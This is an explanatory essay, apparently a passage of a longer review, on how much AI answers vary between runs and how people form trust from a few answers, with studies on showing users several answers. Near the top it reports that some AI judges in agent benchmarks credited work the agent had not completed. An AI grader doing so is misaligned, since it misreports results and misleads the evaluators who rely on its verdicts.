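Averaging three grades per output would cut the variance from 0.224 to 0.164 without running the agent again, which is useful if each run is expensive. If a run costs no more than a grade, new runs are better than repeated grades of the same output. The average of six outputs graded once each has a variance of 0.037, compared with 0.082 for two outputs graded three times each.

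In this example, the judge's random errors also lower the average from the true 70% to 66%, and grading more runs the same way won't correct that. Taking the majority of three grades for each output would raise the average to about 69%.

The same approach can test how the material given to a judge affects its grades. Khoeurn and colleagues kept their system's final answers fixed but removed a record of its internal checks from the material they gave the judge, and some grades changed. To attribute such changes to the missing record, an evaluator also needs to know how many grades change when the judge grades the same material twice.

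Regrading can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, so someone has to check a sample of its verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 agent tasks from four groups of benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). Some of those verdicts came from AI judges that credited work the agent had not completed. Others came from fixed programs, which give the same verdict every time but can reject a valid solution because it doesn't match the expected one.

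## How do people form trust from a few answers?

People mostly judge an AI model from one answer to each of several questions, then apply that impression to questions they haven't asked. They seldom ask the same question several times, which is the only way to see how much the answers vary from run to run.

Someone who asks each question once can't distinguish a model that always gets the same nine questions in ten right from one that has a 90% chance on every question. Asking each question twice could reveal the difference, because the first model would never give one right and one wrong answer to the same question, while the second would do so 18% of the time. But asking ten times what year a bridge opened shows how steady a model is on that question and very little about its accuracy on others.

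### What a few right answers prove

A system that is right 95% of the time gives three right answers in a row with probability 0.95³, or 0.86. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the probability is 0.51. Three successes therefore favour the better system by only 1.7 to 1. A user who initially thought the two equally likely should now be 63% sure of having the better one.

| What the user sees | Chance if 95% reliable | Chance if 80% reliable | Odds for the better system |
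|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right | 86% | 51% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 right | 60% | 11% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 32% | 27% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 18 right | 40% | 2% | 22 to 1 |

The worse system is four times as likely to give a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels out the evidence from about eight right ones. It is therefore sensible for users to react more strongly to an error than to a success when errors are rare. The table also assumes that the user recognises every wrong answer.

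### Do users ask again?

There is little data on how often people ask a chatbot the same question again. *MeanCache* (2024), a paper about storing chatbot answers for reuse, looked at 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students. On average, 31% of a user's queries closely resembled one they had sent before. That figure includes reworded questions, so exact repeats must be rarer.

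*WaLLM* (2025) describes a question-answering chatbot on WhatsApp with 96 users. Its "Get Better Answer" feature, which produces an alternative reply, accounted for about a quarter of casual and regular users' activity with the service's interactive features. People will evidently ask again when a button makes it easy, but they often didn't when the reply was bad. The researchers judged about 9% of a sample of replies unacceptable, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases users didn't correct the reply, reword the question or ask for a new answer. Most of these unchallenged replies came well into a user's history, so early experimenting doesn't explain them. The sample contained only about 30 bad replies, so the two-thirds figure is rough.

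Some of those users may have noticed the error and moved on. If they hadn't noticed, and everyone missed errors at the same rate, a system that is right 80% of the time would look right 93% of the time. Three apparent successes would then favour the 95% system over the 80% one by only 1.2 to 1. Checking seems to be uncommon elsewhere too. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

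A user who judges a model by regenerating answers in the same conversation could conclude that it is less consistent than it is. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) describes giving ChatGPT a 26-question physics test 60 times, with a new chat for every question. The researchers avoided the "regenerate" option because it tended to produce an answer that differed from the first.

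### From one question to another

A user who has seen one answer has to guess what it implies about other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate.

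The researchers then trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs that change beliefs in the training data, but the gap between them fits the arithmetic above. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to lower them.

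Judging ability from a few answers is reasonable with people, since someone who can't add probably can't do calculus, but it works less well with language models. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, then failed a plain arithmetic problem. It also correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a football match, but got a nearly identical question wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

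A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, while users of the second may conclude that it can do all maths and so get more wrong answers.

The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker. When the researchers simulated users who rely on a model if they think it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best among the eight models tested. With a 99% threshold it came last, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. Each score was based on 500 simulated pairs, so the order could be noise.

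Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested how people react to unhelpful answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were close to what a person might have said and others were not. All were equally uninformative, but the less humanlike ones significantly reduced trust and future engagement. The experiment's registration, *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, defines engagement as choosing the chatbot over a set of articles. In the lab, people also assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are hard for AI, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). An odd mistake on an easy question can therefore discourage people from using a system that would have done well on the questions they care about.

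### How fast do beliefs change?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one AI assistant on three tasks. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar mistakes, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

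To judge whether people learned fast enough, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their first estimate, so they asked what the person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Suppose someone starts at 70% and expects to drop to 64% after a wrong answer. They are reasoning as if they had already seen ten answers, seven of them right, because one more wrong answer would make it 7 out of 11, or 64%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, then gives how much their estimate should change after each later answer.

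Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. In the grammar task, three of the ten answers were right. The person in the example should have finished at 10 out of 20, or 50%, and would have finished at about 60% by moving half as far. Both figures are far above the true 30%, so even a perfect learner with that starting belief would need many more than ten answers to get close to it. The estimate of "half" is somewhat uncertain because it relies on people's predictions of their own reactions. If they exaggerated how much one answer would sway them, they learned better than the comparison suggests.

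Impressions also carried over from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality, since accuracy on one task had no bearing on accuracy on the next. But participants couldn't have known that, and some carry-over would be sensible with a real model because good models tend to be good at many things. People who trusted automation more in general also gave higher estimates before seeing any answers on a task, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

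People acted on these beliefs. Someone who put the AI's accuracy at 90% had roughly twice the odds of letting it answer as someone who put it at 50%. People who were confident in their own ability were less likely to hand over the task.

In *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 102 Colombian students chose whom to trust without seeing any answers. For each of 30 imaginary situations, they said whether they would rather turn to a chatbot or a person. The researchers analysed the choices and response times with a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds. The drift rate, which is the average speed and direction of that accumulation, was −1.26 on factual matters, towards the AI, and 0.70 on personal matters, towards the human. The starting point was almost exactly halfway between the thresholds.

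Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas infer that the students had little initial bias, and suggest that people may trust AI on factual questions without enough scrutiny. But the "evidence" in this model is whatever came to mind as a student read the situation, so a fast drift could come from a settled opinion that chatbots are good at facts as easily as from careful weighing. The study helps explain how people choose between sources they already have views about, but it can't show how they would learn from an AI's answers.

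### What errors do to trust

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. Participants who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

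| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the observed success rate multiplied by the reward. It falls by 20 cents from top to bottom, but the bids fall by only 6 cents, even though participants had seen a summary of the results. This looks like the same slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found. But participants also had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and doubts about those instructions may have lowered all the bids and narrowed the differences between them. Since everyone saw at least one error, the experiment can't show how much the first error lowers trust.

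Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more harm than errors on hard ones. Average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) did find a modest effect of difficulty. When an AI failed to spot someone near railway tracks, its rating dropped by about 30 points even if the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more if a human would have seen the person easily. Missing a person on a railway is a much more serious mistake than drawing a diagram badly, which may be why a single error lowered the rating so much in that study.

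Outside the laboratory, many people say that errors haven't changed how much they trust chatbots. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large loss apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of such an error. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Others relied on the chatbot for everyday questions but not for important ones.

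If a system stays the same, three errors in ten answers mean the same whether they come first or last, but people don't seem to treat them that way. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes earlier work by the same team in which good and bad first impressions affected both how much people relied on a system and how they thought it worked. Biswas and colleagues cite a study in which people instead gave too much weight to the most recent result. Either habit would let two users who saw the same number of errors, in a different order, reach different conclusions.

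Learning the true outcome after each answer ought to help. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date. Participants gave a probability, saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and revised their own. Some then learned what the couple had done. The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice:

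(final prediction − first prediction)/(AI's prediction − first prediction)

If someone starts at 40% and the AI gives 60%, a final answer of 60% has a weight of 1 and a final answer of 50% has a weight of 0.5. A final answer of 70% overshoots the advice and has a weight of 1.5, while one of 30% moves away from it and has a weight of −0.5.

Feedback raised the average weight people gave the AI's advice, but it also made their reactions more extreme, with overshooting rising from 8.5% of predictions to 21.3% and contradicting from 3.2% to 6.6%. Accuracy improved only slightly, and in one of the two experiments the improvement could have been chance. Going moderately beyond the advice still helped on average, while going far beyond it did harm. People were especially likely to contradict the AI after following its advice on one couple and doing worse as a result. They gave that single result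 too much weight, because an AI that is right 79% of the time will still be wrong on about one couple in five.

### Thirty answers in a court opinion

Few users ask an AI the same question many times, but an American judge did in 2024, in the Eleventh Circuit case *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter, without touching anyone. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim, and the court held that its earlier decisions required it to find that Deleon had done so.

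Judge Kevin Newsom agreed that those decisions were binding but wrote separately that they were wrong, because the ordinary meaning of the phrase doesn't cover a pointed gun. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, and so asked ChatGPT and Claude for its ordinary meaning. When asked again, Claude gave a slightly different answer, which Newsom said "rocked me back on my heels a little bit".

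Newsom then put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. He opened a new chat every time because his second try with Claude had been in the same chat as the first, and he realised that the earlier exchange might have influenced it. The thirty answers differed in length, structure and choice of examples. But ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers in every answer, and Gemini's examples, such as holding and tying, were also physical. Newsom called this shared content a "common core" and took it as a reason to be more confident in the definition.

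Judge Newsom's opinion gives two reasons not to worry about the remaining differences. Chatbots choose their words partly at random by design, and people vary too. If someone could ask every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, the replies would differ in wording but share a core, which Newsom takes to be the ordinary meaning. A little variation might even make a chatbot a better guide to how people talk. He proposes using chatbots only alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools, and describes the test as "not perfectly scientific". *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* (Calvert, 2024) praises the willingness to experiment.

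Critics replied in *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. They asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question Newsom had raised in an earlier case. It said yes in 68 answers, no in 18, and in the other 14 that it could be under certain conditions. The critics argue that such answers are "the opinion of the one", not "data from the many". A chatbot has one set of training data and one network, so asking it 100 times differs from asking 100 people.

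The critics are right that repeated runs estimate one model's answer distribution, which depends on settings unrelated to how people speak. If the trampoline answer depended on a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the share of yes answers from 68% to about 90%, with no change in what English speakers think. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may still reflect common usage, but checking this would require comparing its answers with a survey of real speakers.

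The proportions of varying answers can be replicated, though a single answer can't, so the critics go too far when they say replication is impossible. If the model and its settings stayed the same, another 100 runs would probably give between 55 and 81 yes answers.

Ten runs are also a small sample of what a model might say. The limit for a test without failures applies here too, so ten matching answers are still compatible with a dissent rate of up to 26%. Pooling all thirty runs lowers the limit to about 10%, but only for the average of the three chatbots. Fewer runs would be much weaker evidence. At the rates the critics found, someone who asked ChatGPT about the trampoline three times would have had a 31% chance of getting three yeses and seeing no disagreement.

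The two tests also used different kinds of questions. The trampoline question was whether a term covered a disputed case, and the answers split. Newsom asked only for a definition, and explained in a footnote that this is how judges use dictionaries. Models may give the same definition but different answers about whether it covers a cashier held at gunpoint, which Newsom didn't test in his thirty runs.

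## Does showing people several answers improve their judgement?

Seeing several answers makes people more cautious when the answers disagree, but there is little evidence that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Users seldom ask a question twice, so a chatbot could run each question several times and show them the results. Experiments with such displays have measured general trust in the AI, how often people accept its right and wrong answers, and how often their final decisions are right.

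These outcomes don't always improve together. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. Users accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so their final answers are right on

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70%

of questions. If a new display makes them accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 75%, although they have become worse at rejecting errors. If the chatbot were right only 25% of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy from 50% to 45%.

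### Trust falls when answers conflict

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person gave an answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. The researchers took one right and one wrong passage from ChatGPT, edited them to have the same structure, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. The passages therefore imitate repeated runs but are not a natural sample of them.

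People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower than people whose passages agreed, but average comprehension was about the same in both groups. Conflict appeared to improve comprehension only after adjusting for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. That improvement was statistically significant with two passages but not with three.

That adjustment is hard to interpret. When two passages conflict, one is always right and the other wrong, so the share of right passages already determines whether they conflict. The comprehension score also counted naming the right country, which is easier for someone who has just read its name.

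The study's data on changed answers are easier to interpret. The table shows how many people switched to the answer that all or most of their passages gave, out of those whose first answer was different.

| First answer | Every passage gave the other answer | Two of three passages gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the passages were right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right, and the passages were wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

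A single dissenting passage made people more willing to keep their own answer rather than rely on the AI, but the effect was about the same whether their answer was right or wrong. The groups are small, so a modest difference between the rows could have gone unnoticed.

Many people who saw three passages seem to have chosen the answer that appeared most often. One was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate models that were 50% to 98% accurate. Two passages improved comprehension over one at every accuracy level, but three reduced it unless accuracy was close to 100%. They suggest that the extra reading led people to skim, and recommend showing one answer from a model that is right more than 90% of the time and two from a less accurate one. Those thresholds are weak evidence for how to design a chatbot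 because they come from a single question about Nobel prizes.

A smaller study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions. Each person saw a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten, and another set of ten with colours marking similar sentences. Ratings of trust, workload and how human the system seemed did not differ significantly between the three displays, but with 19 people the study would probably have detected only a large effect. It relied on questionnaires and interviews and did not test whether people's final answers improved.

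In the interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from variation, which suggests one reason why average trust might not move. One person who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, took the differences as a sign that the model knew many facts. Several people used agreement between answers as a check on accuracy.

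### Do people find more errors?

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI to describe images and couldn't check its answers by looking. Each worked through nine difficult images, such as a blurry medicine bottle and a crowded map. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed wrong, speculative or matters of opinion. They heard one description for three of the images, heard a list of nine descriptions for another three, and used a display that combined nine descriptions for the other three.

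| | One description | List of nine | Combined display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The paper's headline figure, a 4.9-fold increase in unreliable claims identified, compares all 118 flags under the combined display with the 24 for single descriptions, so it includes mistaken flags and matters of opinion. Correct flags alone rose by a similar factor, from 18 to 91, and mistaken flags did not become a larger share of the total.

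But nine descriptions also contain more errors than one. If each has two errors, one of them unique to it, the nine contain at least ten different errors. Chen and colleagues counted the errors people found, not the share they found, so the result doesn't establish that people became 4.9 times better at spotting errors. It does show that people who hear one description are seldom suspicious of it, even when the image is hard to describe.

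The experiment also can't isolate run-to-run variance, because the nine descriptions came from three runs each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o described a coffee table's top as marble in all three runs, Claude described it as glass in all three, and Gemini described it as marble twice and wood once. Someone who had repeated the question to GPT-4o or Claude alone would have seen no disagreement.

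When participants had several descriptions, they gave inconsistency as the reason for about 95% of their flags. Relying on inconsistency sometimes misled them. One person flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no test has the same weakness.

### Contradictions within one answer

A larger experiment measured all three outcomes, but its inconsistencies were within a single answer, not between runs. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

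Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One, from Theta, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

| Wrong answer from Theta | People who agreed with it | People whose final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| With a consistent explanation | 83.3% | 16.7% |
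| With a self-contradictory explanation | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| With no explanation | 73.2% | 26.8% |

A contradiction in an explanation roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so the three questions with contradictions may also have been easier to get right. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also put people off right answers.

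Contradictions within an answer may be more useful than differences between runs. An attentive reader can work out from the two population figures that Brazil has about half the continent's people. If one run gives the answer yes and another gives no, the reader learns only that at least one of them is wrong.

When Theta gave no explanation, adding links to sources raised people's agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered their agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. People also spent about 11 seconds longer on each question when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. None of the experiments with several answers has shown a comparable improvement in both directions.

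### Lists, summaries and percentages

A full list of answers leaves nothing out, but it takes a long time to read. At 240 words a minute, one answer of 180 words takes 45 seconds and ten take seven and a half minutes. Few people will read that much for an everyday question. In interviews for *RELIC* (2023), a tool that shows how well other runs support each claim, one person said that even with ten answers they would pick three at random to inspect.

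Comparing several answers takes more effort for people who use screen readers, because they hear the text in order and have to remember earlier versions. In Chen and colleagues' study, 13 of the 15 participants said that the list of nine descriptions contained too much information. The study also offered two combined formats. One merged the descriptions into a single text with the variants side by side, as in "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". The other was a short summary with separate headings for agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned. Eleven participants ranked the summary first. Several found the merged text useful for graphs and unfamiliar subjects, but others found it overwhelming.

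A summary saves reading time, but a language model has to write it, which adds another possible source of error. In this case Gemini 2.5 Pro split the nine descriptions into separate facts and grouped the ones that conflicted. If the model merges two claims that differ, the user won't learn about the disagreement. Colour highlighting leaves the original texts intact, but Swoopes and colleagues found no measurable reduction in workload when they added it to ten answers.

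An agreement percentage is the quickest to read. For the bridge question, a chatbot could display "1931 (70%)". Lee and colleagues propose showing a passage for each of the two most frequent answers, along with the share of runs that gave each one. Users would read only two passages but get information from many more runs, though Lee and colleagues did not test this design.

A user could easily read a percentage such as 70% as the chance that the answer is right, which is true only if the model is well calibrated. The percentage also depends on how software groups the answers, and Wu and colleagues found that automatic measures of consistency don't match people's judgements very well. In the coffee table example, "glass (33%)" means that one model gave this answer every time, but it could equally have meant that three models each gave it once. Chen and colleagues also offered counts for each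 model, such as "3 of 3 GPT", which show the difference.

Five participants liked the counts best, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator, and two chose phrases such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous. The study did not test which of these led to better judgements.

### What if the answers agree and are wrong?

Seeing several matching answers could make people trust an error more than seeing it once. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 45% of runs and the right one in 35%. Three runs will all give that wrong answer about 9% of the time and all give the right one about 4% of the time. A user who sees three matching answers is about twice as likely to be looking at that wrong answer as at the right one. If the model makes the same error in every run, the answers shown will always match.

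Ding's GPQA results showed that answers with high agreement are often wrong on hard questions. Models from different providers also made the same confident errors more often than chance would predict, so adding other companies' models wouldn't always expose them.

Some people treat agreement between answers as enough reason to trust them. One of Swoopes and colleagues' participants said that after always getting the same main answer, "I wouldn't even check Google". A person interviewed for RELIC planned to trust a model if its first three answers agreed, while knowing that three might not be enough. Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their own materials include an example, a logic puzzle that asks which of three women has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper begin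 by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family, although two of those eight go on to name Clarissa too.

Researchers have tested this danger with other kinds of agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had people in Japan make 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Each adviser was a different decision tree (a simple prediction program) that was right 70% of the time. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority of a three-adviser panel.

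| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous / split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Speed dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

Unanimous advice helped people correct their mistakes but also led them to abandon right answers. People's final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

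People have some reason to follow a unanimous panel more readily, because independent advisers who agree are more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. Agreement between the separate verdicts was no sign that the overall verdict was right, because the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed.

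Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect came from cases where the verdicts agreed, and seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. Final accuracy rose by about 2 points, which could be chance. At these rates, accuracy would have fallen slightly if the AI had been right only half the time.

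Two other studies had similar results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams took advice from two AIs. They switched to a right answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, compared with 68% on average, but they gave up right answers more often when both AIs gave the same wrong one. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that a majority among several AI agents changed people's opinions sooner and more on factual matters than on matters of preference.

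Experience may not correct this misplaced trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who never learned the right answers were as easily persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right.

None of these experiments showed people several runs of one language model that all made the same error. Lee and colleagues' study comes closest. Of nine people who began with the right answer and then read three passages that all gave the wrong one, eight gave up their answer. But so did all three of the people who read just one wrong passage. Agreement between passages could hardly add to an effect that strong, and the groups are far too small to detect a difference.

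A proper test would use questions on which a model repeats the same error, and randomly assign people to see either one run or five matching runs. If 80% accept the error after one run and 90% after five, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The test should also include questions that the model gets right every time, since the benefit of extra trust in correct answers could outweigh the harm of extra trust in errors if the model is usually right.
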